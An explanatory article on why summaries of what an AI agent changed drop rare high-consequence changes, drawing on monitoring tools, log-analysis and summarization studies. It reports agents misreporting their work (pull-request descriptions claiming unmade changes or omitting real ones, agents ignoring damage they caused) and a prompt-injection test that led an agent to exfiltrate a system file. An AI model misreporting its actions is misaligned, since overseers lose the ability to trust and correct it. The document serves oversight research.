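# Keeping rare high-consequence changes visible in summaries of what an AI agent changed

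## From thousands of change records to a short description

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by using tools. It runs commands, edits files and sends requests to other services, then reads the results and decides on the next step. It usually has the privileges of the person or account that started it, so it can delete anything they can. When it finishes, someone has to accept the work, usually without having watched it happen. They get a change summary, which is a short description of what the agent altered, written by a program, a language model or the agent itself.

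The summary condenses a much longer set of change records. Operating systems, cloud platforms and databases can write one of these entries automatically each time something in them appears, changes or disappears. One task can produce thousands. Nearly all of them describe routine changes, which are frequent, expected and easy to reverse. A few may describe high-consequence changes, which could cause serious loss, exposure or outage even if the record looks minor. A summary that leaves out one of these high-consequence changes has an omission, even if every statement in it is true.

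### What a change record contains, and what writes it

A complete record includes the time, the actor, the action, the object, and the value before and after the change. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* shows a record from CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon's cloud platform. At 21:33:41 on 19 July 2023, a user named Mary_Major performed the action "StartLogging" on the object "myTrail". The record also includes her network address, the program she used, and that she had signed in without a second factor.

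AWS's list of the fields in a CloudTrail record includes the request parameters and the service's response, but no field for the previous value. Someone who reads that a setting is now 1 has to find out elsewhere that it used to be 35.

Infrastructure plans are better in this respect. HashiCorp's Terraform creates and alters servers, databases and permissions according to configuration files, and it produces a plan before it acts. The machine-readable form of that plan, described in HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, has an entry for each object and contains both the prior state and the planned values. But the plan covers only what Terraform is about to do. If an agent bypasses Terraform and changes a database through the cloud provider's own interface, the change can show up only afterwards, as "drift" between the saved state and the real one.

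Records made closer to the machine are shorter and far more numerous. *SAGA* (2024), a paper on generating artificial audit logs, gives their usual form as subject, operation, object, as in "the program WinRAR creates an archive file". Windows and Linux both include tools that write such entries. Database servers can also keep audit logs, which record the account and the statement it ran. Some file systems keep a journal of changes. One is YoloFS, described by Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which holds an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user commits them. Each journal entry for a staged, deleted or renamed file also records what the path pointed to before.

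All of these are instrumentation, meaning parts of a system that record changes independently of what the agent says it did. Agents also keep their own log, usually called a trajectory, of their reasoning, their commands and the output, but its smallest unit is one command. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the trajectory shows a script that ran and exited without error, while the system log for the same moment shows the script opening the user's private login key and then connecting to an outside host. Agents also often fail to acknowledge their own mistakes. In 68% of the damage reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent had reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

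The volume of records is also high because one command can have many effects. In another run that Bühler and colleagues recorded, a short piece of code counted as one action in the trajectory but opened 35 connections to look up seven titles. Software upgrades produce far more records. *SLEUTH* (2018), a paper on reconstructing attacks from audit logs, reports measurements from an ordinary upgrade of an Ubuntu server with no attacker or AI agent involved. The upgrade changed 110 packages in 13 minutes. It wrote about 1,800 binary files and added 2.17 million events to the audit log, roughly 1,200 for each of those files. The number of records therefore depends heavily on where in the system activity is recorded, and an agent that performed the same upgrade would generate just as many.

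### AgentSight, step by step

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an open-source tool of the same name for monitoring AI agents. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator attach small, pre-checked programs to points inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Suppose an agent opens a shell, the shell starts a package manager, and the package manager starts an unpacking tool. Linux signals each new process and each newly loaded program, and AgentSight uses these signals to build a process tree with the agent at its root. Its probes also monitor calls that open files, start programs or connect to the network. For each event, a filter inside the kernel checks whether the process responsible is in the tree and drops the event if it isn't. The output therefore excludes changes that an unrelated mail server makes to its own files at the same time.

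The remaining events go to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which fills in details such as the full path of a file and then tries to connect each event with the model's response that led to it. To make this possible, AgentSight also captures the agent's traffic with its language model at the point where the encryption library holds it in plain text. The program matches events to responses by descent in the process tree, closeness in time (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds), and whether a file name, address or command from the response appears in the event. A second language model then receives the assembled log and writes an assessment. AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average across three developer tasks.

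In one test, Zheng and colleagues hid an instruction on a web page that led an agent to send a system file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37 without losing the important one, and the second model recognised the attack. This was a single case, with an attack set up to be found, and the paper reports no check of what the merging left out.

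Filtering by process tree removes events caused by other programs, but it keeps the agent's own routine work because it checks only who caused an event, not what the event did. The thousandth library file that a package manager unpacks and the one command that removes a backup both come from descendants of the agent, so both pass. Zheng and colleagues describe the task as separating the agent's activity, the "signal", from the operating system's background noise. That definition is sensible for tracing an attack, but most of the signal is also noise to someone deciding whether to accept an upgrade. When AgentSight followed six agents working together on one software repository, 3,153 events remained after the merging.

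The filter can also drop too much. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that writes a script and schedules it to run an hour later. The system's scheduler does not descend from the agent, so the script's actions fall outside the process tree and the filter drops them. Their tool labels the files an agent writes and passes the label to any process that later opens them. In a trial of this case, it traced the delayed run back to the original request, but it produced 165 raw log entries for five exchanges with the model. Bao and colleagues infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss the delayed run. They have not yet compared the tools directly on such cases, but the inference looks sound.

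The choice of which operations to record also matters. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reduces a program's interactions with the kernel to six operations: loading a program, copying a process, exiting, reading, writing and renaming. Deleting a file is not one of them, so a monitor limited to these six could trace which programs had read a backup file but have no record that the file was deleted.

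### Five stages between record and reader

In those last two cases, the loss happens at capture, the first of five stages, when instruments record events. A program then groups related records, and a rule or a model selects what to include. A writer, nearly always a machine, puts the selection into words, and a person reads the result. A change can be lost at any of these stages.

Some losses at capture are deliberate. Bühler and colleagues leave out frequent system calls whose entries name no file, host or program. This keeps the log manageable and loses little information, since an earlier call has usually named the file already. CloudTrail omits a request's parameters when they exceed 100 kilobytes, so the log can show that a very large change happened but not what it contained. Other losses are accidental. In the attack exercises in *SLEUTH*, separate teams produced the logs, and twice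 their recording failed during an attack. Later stages can't recover what was never recorded, whereas a change lost at a later stage is still in the log for anyone who goes back to look.

Grouping changes is harmless as long as the changes in each group are alike. Bühler and colleagues turn each run into a list of commands, files and hosts with a count for each, and they accept that the list no longer shows which process did what. Zhong and colleagues replay the YoloFS journal to get net changes. In their worked example, six file operations reduce to one renamed folder, one deleted file and one modified file. Grouping becomes harmful when one heading covers unlike changes, such as "removed old files" for three hundred temporary files and a database copy.

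Selecting the important records depends on someone knowing in advance what to look for. The software in *SLEUTH* cut one log of 38.5 million events to a graph of 130, and over eight staged attacks it kept 174 of the 176 programs, files and connections that mattered. Its simplification step removed the other two because nobody had listed the files involved as sensitive. Once the researchers marked the two files as sensitive, the software kept them.

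A change can survive selection and still vanish in the wording. Terraform condenses a plan into one line, and a forum thread, *Terraform plan*, shows a typical one: "Plan: 0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy." The count is correct. It would read exactly the same if the one change were a corrected label or a customer database opened to the internet. (The details are in the plan itself, for those who open it.)

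A summary's usefulness also depends on how carefully people read it. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, typically because the user had switched off the agent's permission requests rather than answer hundreds of them. In another 31, the user did get a request, but it showed a command without indicating its effects. These figures are only indirect evidence about summaries, because permission requests come before an action and change summaries come after it. Still, people who approve requests without checking them probably don't read a closing report more carefully.

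### A constructed example: 12,000 records from one upgrade

The following case is invented, with round numbers, so that the same set of records can serve to test one method after another.

A web shop asks an agent to upgrade its servers. The agent does so, the shop keeps running, and the instruments hold 12,000 change records. Of these, 11,400 are package files the upgrade wrote to disk, and 480 are restarts and cache refreshes. Another 117 are harmless one-off changes, each of a different type, such as a corrected time zone, a new login banner, or a renamed log file. The remaining three are high-consequence changes.

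| Action | Object | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant role | Deployment account | Limited role | Owner |
| Delete snapshot | Last weekly database snapshot | Present | Gone |
| Change setting | Backup retention | 35 days | 1 day |

The shop's release scripts use the deployment account to put new versions on the servers. As owner, the account can do anything in the shop's cloud project, including granting access to others, and so can anyone who gets its password or key. The snapshot was a full copy of the database, and the only weekly one still in storage. Backup retention is the number of days the provider keeps its automatic daily copies. An agent could make these changes without malice, since a permission error during the release, a full disk and a storage bill would be enough to make each step look reasonable at the time.

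Three records in 12,000 is one in 4,000. They also look much like the other records, since each is a single line in a log, and the 117 harmless one-offs are just as rare. The changes took place at the cloud provider, so a tracer on the agent's machine may show only that a program connected to the provider. The three records would therefore come from the provider's audit log. If that log works like CloudTrail, it also lacks the column of old values.

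Now suppose the agent closes its work with this summary:

1. Upgraded the packages on all of the shop's servers (11,400 files written).
2. Restarted services and refreshed caches as needed (480 operations).
3. Made 120 other one-off changes.
4. All servers passed their health checks after the upgrade.
5. The shop is online and test orders go through.

Every line is true, and the counts add up to 12,000, so a reader who checks the total against the log will find no records missing. The owner role, the snapshot and the retention setting are all counted among the 120 records in the third line. If a faulty update damages the order table the following week and nobody notices for two days, the shop will have no copy of the database from before the damage.

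## Why shortening removes rare items

The agent could have written the third line of its summary, "Made 120 other one-off changes", without acting in bad faith. Anyone who has to fit 12,000 records into five lines looks for statements that cover many records at once. The owner role, the deleted snapshot and the shortened retention period are one record each. Summarizers tend to select whatever resembles the rest of the input, and under a tight length limit they reduce the remainder to general phrases.

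### How a summarizer scores an outlier

The preference for typical items is easiest to see in extractive summarizers, an older kind of program that copies a few sentences from a text unchanged. They choose sentences by scoring each one for salience, the importance a summarizer assigns to an item. The earliest programs counted how often a sentence's words appeared in the whole text. *LexRank* (Erkan and Radev, 2011) instead measured how similar sentences were to each other, on the assumption that a sentence resembling many others is central to the topic.

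Their method turns each sentence into a list of word counts. It multiplies each count by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in a large collection and n is the number that contain the word. This gives "the" almost no weight and a medical term a lot. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine between their lists, which is 0 if they share no words and 1 if they are identical. The program links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.1. A sentence's simplest score is its number of links, including one to itself.

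Erkan and Radev score 11 sentences from 1998 news reports about Iraq and the United Nations weapons inspectors. The top sentence, in which a UN envoy announces that Iraq still refuses to cooperate, scores 9. A sentence about British warplanes getting permission to join the bombing scores 5. Two sentences score only 2, including the Russian foreign minister's demand that Iraq resume work with the inspectors. A summary made of the three highest-scoring sentences would mention Iraq's refusal three times and leave out the warplanes.

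The extra weight for unusual words makes unusual sentences more likely to be dropped. In the cosine formula, only shared words add to the numerator, while all of a sentence's words add to the denominator. A word that no other sentence uses therefore makes its sentence less similar to the rest, and rarer words have a larger effect because they carry more weight.

LexRank itself adds a refinement, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a sentence that is itself central:

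p(u) = sum of p(v) / deg(v), over every sentence v linked to u

Here p is a sentence's score and deg is its number of links. Solving this for the Iraq example gives the top sentence 15% of the total score and the bottom two 3% each. Erkan and Radev introduced the refinement for collections that include an unrelated document by mistake. That document's sentences may resemble one another and so gain links, but a general summary should contain none of them. This aim is sensible for news, but in change records the unrelated item may be the one the reader most needs.

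Suppose a program scored the web shop's 12,000 records by counting links, and that records of one kind resemble each other and nothing else. Each package file would score 11,400, each restart or cache refresh 480, and each of the 120 one-off changes 1. Practical extractors skip near-duplicates, so a five-line summary would give one line to a package file, one to a restart or cache refresh, and three to records from the 120 tied one-off changes. If the program broke ties at random, the chance that at least one of the three high-consequence changes appeared would be 7.4%, and the chance that all three appeared would be one in 280,840. Scoring records by rarity would not separate those three from the other 117 either, since it would raise all 120 together.

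### What a length limit does to the wording

A language model writes its own sentences, so it can mention all 120 one-off changes without choosing among them. The cost is in the wording. The retention change could appear in any of these forms:

- Cut backup retention from 35 days to 1 day.
- Changed the backup retention period.
- Changed backup settings.
- Updated settings.

All four versions are true, and each is shorter than the one before. From the second version on, a reader can't tell whether the shop now keeps its backups for longer or for less time, so the danger is no longer visible. The last version is useful to a writer short of space because it also covers the corrected time zone and the new login banner.

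This affects routine changes much less. A reader can learn nearly everything worth knowing about 11,400 records from the short phrase "Upgraded the packages" because those records are alike. The one-off changes have little in common, so any phrase that covers them all has to be vague. Naming each of them in nine words, as in the first version above, would take 1,080 words, while the agent's whole summary has 44.

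Naming only the three changes that matter would take about 21 words: "Made the deployment account an owner. Deleted the last weekly database snapshot. Cut backup retention from 35 days to 1 day." Almost any summary has room for that. But a writer who doesn't know which three of the 120 changes matter has to name all of them or none.

### Counting records and weighing them

A summary that omits the three changes still covers 11,997 of the 12,000 records, or 99.975%. That percentage doesn't reflect how important the omitted changes are, because it gives a library file and an owner role equal weight.

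The alternative is to give each change a weight, according to how much harm could follow if the reader doesn't know about it. The loss is then the share of the total weight that the summary leaves out:

weighted loss = weight of the omitted changes / weight of all changes

If there are n routine changes of weight 1 and k high-consequence changes of weight w, and the summary omits exactly the k, this becomes

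L = kw / (n + kw)

With n = 11,997, k = 3 and w = 10,000, the loss is 30,000 / 41,997, or about 71%. The same omission left coverage at 99.975%.

The weight of 10,000 is an assumption, and the result depends on it:

| Weight of each high-consequence change | Weighted loss if the summary omits all three |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025% |
| 100 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 4,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 71% |
| 100,000 | 96% |

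Converting these weights to hours makes them easier to judge. If an unnoticed routine change takes a minute to fix on average, a weight of 10,000 means about 167 hours, or four working weeks. That is a reasonable figure for losing a shop's order history. Someone who thought the three changes would each take less than a day to repair would use a weight in the hundreds, and could reasonably worry less.

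By the same formula, a summary that listed only the three changes would cover 0.025% of the records but lose just 29% of the weight.

To account for vague wording, let c be the share of what the reader needs to know about a change that survives in the summary, from 0 to 1. The loss is then the sum of w(1 − c) over all changes, divided by the sum of w. The result depends heavily on how an evaluator sets c for a line such as "Made 120 other one-off changes". If c is 1 whenever a record falls under some statement, the loss is zero. An evaluator who asks whether the reader could learn of the owner role from that line will instead set c to 0 and get a loss of about 72%. The 117 harmless changes account for only 0.3 percentage points of that, so describing them vaguely adds little to the loss.

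### What language models keep when space runs out

Language models have no hand-written formula for ranking information by importance, so researchers have to infer the ranking from what the models keep in summaries. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarize documents at progressively shorter lengths of 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. The documents were clinical-trial abstracts, sections of research papers in two fields and, for models that could take long inputs, meeting transcripts.

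For each kind of document, the researchers drew up 10 to 21 questions that most such documents answer, such as which condition a trial treated. One model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims. Another program checked which of those claims each summary supported. A question that a ten-word summary can still answer is more salient to the summarizing model than one that needs a two-hundred-word summary.

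As summaries got shorter, the models dropped information in a clear order. In summaries of the clinical trials, the topic of the study and the condition under treatment survived even at ten words, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mostly at 100 words or more. A model's choices of claims were also stable across five summaries of the same document, agreeing at about 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Models from different developers and of different sizes prioritized broadly similar information, and models from one developer did not consistently agree more with each other than with other developers' models. A second model summarizing the same change records may therefore omit the same items as the first.

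Agreement with people was much weaker. Trienes and colleagues asked 18 specialists, including physicians for the clinical trials, to rate how important each question was. The best correlation between a model's behaviour and these ratings was 0.35. GPT-4o reached 0.25, while a baseline that picked content at random reached 0.22. The correlations were low partly because the specialists disagreed with one another. In astrophysics, their ratings correlated at only 0.16. But the match was also weak where the specialists agreed more. All three physicians rated the significant statistical results of a trial 5 out of 5. Models gave these results a 4 when asked for a rating, but the importance inferred from their summaries was only 2.5.

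This difference between rating and behaviour appeared across the models. The correlation between what a model rated as important and what it kept ranged from 0.12 to 0.56, so asking a model which kinds of change matter is a poor way to predict which ones it will name.

Only 26% of the trial abstracts discussed adverse effects, yet summaries of those abstracts mentioned them fairly consistently. So a language model does not merely keep whatever is common in a genre, and it might well recognise a deleted database snapshot as serious. But the test was far easier than the web shop's case. The abstracts averaged 290 words, so the model had to pick out side effects from perhaps a dozen other sentences, compared with 11,997 other items in the web shop's case.

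Longer inputs seem to make selection worse. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One dataset pairs research papers with summaries for the general public, and they sorted its papers into three equal groups by length. On a five-point scale for informativeness, human summaries beat the average model by 0.18 points for the shortest papers, 0.29 for the middle group and 0.54 for the longest.

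Language models assigned those scores, which exclude each model's judgments of its own work and cover a single dataset. Informativeness is also broader than omission. Still, across the study the human summaries were shorter relative to the source than the models' were, so extra space does not explain the human writers' advantage. When Liu and colleagues told each model to search its draft for missing key claims and revise it, the human win rate on informativeness fell only from 71% to 69%. They suggest that the models also cut low-confidence material while revising.

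Position in the input appears to matter less. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that summaries resembled the beginning of their source slightly more than the rest, with average similarities of 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. In a log sorted by time, a summary would be slightly more likely to omit a cleanup step near the end of a task, such as deleting a snapshot to free disk space, but the effect is too small to explain much of the loss of rare items.

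### Evidence from minority opinions

Research on public consultations is closer to the problem of a few unusual items among many similar ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models summarize large sets of opinions. To examine minority views in detail, its researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariff policy and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Models then summarized each set, and a separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each opinion.

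Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. People can be wrong about whether their views are unusual, so the researchers also used a computer to find opinions whose wording and reasoning differed greatly from others within the same stance or theme, such as the claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models also represented these opinions less well, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two groups of people overlapped by less than 10%, which makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of either definition.

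A smaller group might show a gap by chance, so the researchers also drew random groups of the same size as the outlier groups. The difference for those was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the outlier groups' gaps are real. In the same study's main comparison of 18 models, the best and worst differed by 0.05 to 0.1 on measures such as representativeness. Holding an unusual opinion on tariffs could therefore lower a participant's scores on these measures about as much as having a poor model write the summary. The scoring model is imperfect, since its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, although the correlation for the best general-purpose model was about 0.20.

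*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual quality measures can miss such losses. The study compared two ways of summarizing film critics' reviews. In one, the model received all the reviews and had to reconcile them as it wrote. In the other, a formula first calculated the balance of opinion on each aspect of the film, such as plot or pacing, and the model only put the result into words. With a small model, LLaMA-3B, using the formula raised coverage of the critics' main and contested opinions from 1.45 to 6.89 out of 10, but a standard measure of similarity to the professionally written summary rose only from 0.83 to 0.84.

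The stronger GPT-5 scored about 7 for coverage whether or not selection was separated from writing, so the separation does not help every model equally. Another language model gave the coverage scores, but the researchers checked 50 films by hand and saw the same pattern. The similarity measure has the same weakness as counting records, because most of a summary can match a good one even when the part in dispute is missing.

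### How far the comparison with opinions holds

An agent's change log resembles a public consultation in that most entries repeat a few patterns, the summary has to be short, and the same kinds of model write it. It is reasonable to expect summaries of change logs to favor common items too. The studies do not show how large this effect is, because none of them measured how often a model omits a dangerous change from a summary of change records.

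Rare items make up a much smaller share of the shop's change record than of the tariff opinions. The outlier method marked 108 of roughly 1,000 tariff opinions, or more than one in ten, while the shop's three changes were one in 4,000. The consultation researchers suspect that models overlook the outlying tariff opinions because they are rare. If so, models should overlook rare items in change records more often.

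A summary can also represent an opinion in part. The phrase "concerns about prices" captures something of a participant's unusual argument about prices, which is why the consultation study could score representation on a continuous scale. A deleted snapshot is much harder to represent in part, because a passing reference to storage gives readers little to act on if they can't tell from the summary that the snapshot is gone.

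Words in change records such as "delete", "owner" and "backup" give some warning that a change is important, whereas nothing marks one opinion as more important than the others. A capable model has also been trained on accounts of real outages that use these words. The result on adverse effects suggests that this kind of knowledge can keep a rare item in a summary. It is a weak safeguard for the retention setting, because the record of that change may show little more than a number.

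The most important difference is that each participant in a consultation has an equal claim to be heard, whereas changes have no such claim to be included in a summary. Readers of a consultation summary also want to know how many people hold each view. The shop's 117 harmless one-offs deserve no attention, however rare they are. A method that protected every minority would include the harmless login banner along with the owner role.

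### Why proportional prompting would not rescue the three changes

This difference matters when choosing a remedy. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) proposes a simple one for biased summaries of opinions. The prompt tells the model to work out how many reviews are positive and how many are negative, then write a summary that reflects those frequencies. The idea comes from a finding in psychology that people reason better about "25 out of 100" than about an abstract probability.

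Huang and colleagues tested the prompt on sets of 8 product reviews or 30 political tweets, split evenly or 75 to 25. It often made summaries fairer, especially with larger models and when combined with an instruction to reason step by step or to be fair. Results were mixed for the small Llama 3-8B and for groups of cooperating agents. Giving the model the true counts worked best.

For the web shop, even true counts would not help. The smaller side in these tests made up a quarter of the input, a thousand times the share of the three high-consequence changes. A perfectly proportional summary of 200 words would give those three changes 0.05 words in total, and a summary would need 4,000 lines to give them one line. A model that followed the instruction exactly would leave them out, which would be correct by the standard of proportional representation.

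The agent's summary is already close to what such a prompt asks for, since it gives a correct count for each group of changes. Finer categories would help, because "backups deleted: 1" is a useful line. But producing that line requires deciding that deleted backups need their own category, and counting the changes isn't enough to make that decision.

If the five lines were divided by weight, with each high-consequence change weighted at 10,000, the three high-consequence changes would get about 3.6 lines. Someone would have to set the weights beforehand.

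## Failures found in summaries of logs, plans and code changes

Researchers have documented losses much like the web shop's, but few have studied summaries of what an agent changed. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as investigating a cyberattack from its logs, describing a code change to reviewers, or reporting on a review of files. These studies are useful for identifying the stage at which an item disappeared, but less useful for estimating how often an agent would leave a deleted snapshot out of its report.

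### A list with room for ten

*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model investigates attacks using a condensed version of the logs. A library of queries searches the raw logs for suspicious activity. For each field of interest, such as the address a computer contacted, a query returns the most frequent values and their counts. The system stores these results as chunks of text. When an analyst asks a question, the system retrieves the chunks closest in meaning, and the model answers from those alone.

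The researchers tested eight models on 17 recorded malware infections with 94,948 log events in total. They asked 129 questions and compared the answers with solutions published by security experts. Their main measure was recall, the share of items in the published solution that the model found.

In a case of infection with the Gozi malware, the query used to condense the logs returned only the ten most frequent values. This left out the address of the attackers' eleventh command server, one of the machines from which they controlled the infected computer. The address was in the logs, but the model never received it, and the shortened list gave no sign that anything was missing. Cadet and colleagues fixed this by requesting more values.

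A longer list works when the missing item ranks just below the cutoff, but the web shop would need a much longer one. In a list of its ten most frequent kinds of change, package files would take one place and restarts and cache refreshes together would take another, leaving eight places for 120 changes that each occurred once. If the program broke ties at random, the chance that at least one of the three high-consequence changes appeared would be about 19%. Only a list of 122 entries would be certain to include all three.

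Frequency was also a poor guide in another of the infections. Healthy computers on the same network produced large bursts of login traffic, while the infected one contacted its command server quietly and at regular intervals. The standard queries ignored all traffic to a group of Google addresses because it is usually harmless, but these attackers had put their installer on a Google storage service. Cadet and colleagues had to replace the broad exclusion with narrower ones to keep the whole delivery route in the data. A rule that discards routine changes before a summary is written carries the same risk.

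### How much the model gets to read

A chunk that contains the right answer is useless if the system doesn't retrieve it. Cadet and colleagues varied k, the number of chunks the model received for each question, and averaged recall over the 17 infections. The results for four of the eight models were:

| k | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 40% | 35% | 39% |
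| 3 | 59% | 68% | 71% | 72% |
| 5 | 65% | 78% | 80% | 86% |
| 7 | 69% | 81% | 89% | 94% |
| 14 | 64% | 78% | 89% | 94% |

Seven chunks produced nearly all of the improvement. The prompt length limit had an even larger effect in the largest case, which had three infected computers and 47,991 log events. Raising the limit from 20,000 to 60,000 characters increased recall from 27% to 98%. A more capable model would not have found the evidence missed at the lower limit, because that evidence was not in its prompt.

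The researchers also tried skipping the queries and giving each model as many raw log entries as would fit. In the infection they tested this way, between 22 and 158 of the 3,694 events fit, depending on the model. These were the earliest events, mostly harmless start-up activity, and every model missed all of the attackers' domains and servers. Models that accept longer inputs would get further through the log, but cutting a log off at the input limit always removes its end, where an agent's cleanup steps tend to be.

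A model can also miss more when it is given more text at once. In a separate exercise, attackers broke into a network that ran Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The attack had 26 steps and lasted about 15 minutes. When the researchers split the logs into three windows of about five minutes, Claude and DeepSeek each found 25 of the steps, or 96%. When Claude received the full 15 minutes at once, it found only 62%. The data exceeded the prompt limit, so some of it was missing, and Claude also began to summarize the attack instead of listing its steps. The paper does not separate the two effects.

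The wording of the prompt also mattered. Cadet and colleagues replaced a narrative prompt, which asked for an account of the attack, with an enumeration prompt, which told the model to list each attack step separately with its time. They credit the change with raising Claude and DeepSeek to 96%, but they give no figure for the narrative prompt, so the size of the gain is unknown. A gain is plausible because one sentence in a narrative can cover several steps without naming them, which is harder to do in a list with a time for each entry.

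However, prompting a model to list every step doesn't guarantee a complete list. In the busiest five minutes, which contained 11 steps, Claude and DeepSeek listed all 11. Given the same prompt and all of the extracted evidence, the four GPT models listed between two and five. They relied on records that a detection tool had already labelled as alerts and neglected unlabelled evidence about certificates and logins. Newer models may well do better.

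Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HSMLog*, test more directly how background events affect detection. They trained a small language model to spot misuse of a hardware security module, a device that stores cryptographic keys and performs operations with them. The model labels each window, a fixed number of consecutive log events, as normal or anomalous. The test log combined 15,001 ordinary events from a real system with 100 staged cases of misuse, which averaged about 16 events each. The system's detection stage found 96% of the cases with windows of 20 events, 70% with 25 and 64% with 50. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to unrelated events diluting the evidence.

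Dilution is probably only part of the explanation. With windows of 50 events, the system got credit for 64 cases, yet its matched alerts covered 86% of all the anomalous events, which is more than 64 cases of similar size could plausibly contain. The system merges overlapping alerts into one, and the scoring rule credits each alert to a single case, so some of the "missed" cases were probably covered by an alert credited to a neighbouring case. A person reading that alert would still see one incident where there had been two, but this loss comes from grouping rather than dilution and needs a different remedy.

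The study tested detection rather than summaries, and its cases were much easier to notice than the shop's changes. A typical case could fill about a third of a 50-event window, while the shop's three changes make up one in every 4,000 records.

### What Terraform's plan output leaves out

The closing line of a Terraform plan ("Plan: X to add, Y to change, Z to destroy") counts the objects without identifying them, even when the plan itself records every change in full.

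A Terraform plan might end with the line "Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy." This could mean that Terraform will delete a test server and create a storage folder, or that it will replace the customer database. Some properties can't be changed on an existing object, so to change them Terraform has to destroy the object and create another, which appears in the last line as one addition and one destruction. A replacement database starts out empty unless someone restores the data. The body of the plan names the database and marks it for replacement, but a person who sees only the last line, or an agent's paraphrase of it, can't tell the two cases apart.

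The count has some value, because someone who expected no destruction and sees a 1 knows to look further. The web shop's owner had no such warning in "Made 120 other one-off changes". But the three categories describe what happens to an object, which is only loosely related to how risky the change is. Shortening the backup retention period would come under "change". Terraform often treats a permission grant as an object of its own, so the deployment account's new role could come under "add", which sounds like the safest of the three. This argument is based only on the format, and doesn't show how often people approve a plan they would have refused after reading it.

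Terraform's output can also report changes someone made without Terraform, for example directly through the cloud provider. *New Feature*, a support page from IBM, which now owns Terraform's developer, describes how Terraform's handling of these changes has developed. Early versions silently updated Terraform's saved record of the system to match them. Version 0.15.4 began listing all of them under the note "Objects have changed outside of Terraform". Since version 1.2.0, the note has covered only changes that relate directly to something Terraform proposes to modify in the current run.

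The list was restricted because, in large configurations, the full version was long enough to interrupt people's work. Many of the entries would have been routine, since cloud services adjust some values themselves. In IBM's example, a computing service had raised its own number of processors from 0 to 2. People who scroll past a hundred such entries on every run are likely to stop reading them. The shorter note keeps the differences that help to explain the plan.

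However, a change can be dangerous even if it is unrelated to the current plan. An agent might cut the shop's backup retention to one day through the provider. If the configuration file specifies 35 days, Terraform will propose restoring that value, and the change will be visible. If the file leaves the period to the provider, Terraform has nothing to propose, so the note will omit the change. Version 1.1 would have listed it, perhaps among many harmless entries. IBM itself recommends reviewing outside changes because some may be unexpected.

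The narrower note seems reasonable for someone deciding whether to apply a plan, but it is a bad way to find out what an agent did the night before. The provider's audit log is a better source for that.

### Descriptions of code changes

A pull request is a proposal to change a codebase, with a description for reviewers. When an agent writes both the proposal and the description, the description is a change summary, and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, is the change record. Pull requests are therefore the most relevant large body of evidence on how agents summarize their own changes. Two studies used the same public collection of pull requests and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

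Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for descriptions that didn't match the code. They scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents with the formula

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. File type measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, appear in the diff. Task type measures whether the wording suits the kind of work, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 marked a serious mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored that low.

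The researchers also classified by hand 432 pull requests whose descriptions partly or wholly mismatched the code changes. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. In another 22.0%, it left out significant changes. Such omissions were the most common problem for the agent Cursor, at 52.8% of its mismatches, and for pull requests that reorganized existing code, at 40.5%. These percentages cover only descriptions already known to be faulty, so they don't measure how common omissions are overall.

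The 1.7% figure doesn't show it either. In a check against human judgments, the score found only 55% of the mismatched pull requests. The score is also badly suited to detecting small omissions. Suppose an agent upgrades a library across forty files, cuts a retention period in one line, and describes only the upgrade. If the description is a suitable length, all three parts of the formula can still be high.

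Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) reported a more favourable result in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*. They compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They used the CodeBERT model to turn each pull request's description and diff into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculated the cosine between the two, the same measure LexRank uses for sentences. The average was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. With a second model, the averages were 0.825 for agents and 0.782 for people. They conclude that agents describe their changes at least as consistently as people do.

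Both results can be right, partly because Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests. Projects merged just 115 of Gong and colleagues' 406 pull requests with serious mismatches, so the filter removes most of the worst cases. The few that remain have almost no effect on an average over thousands.

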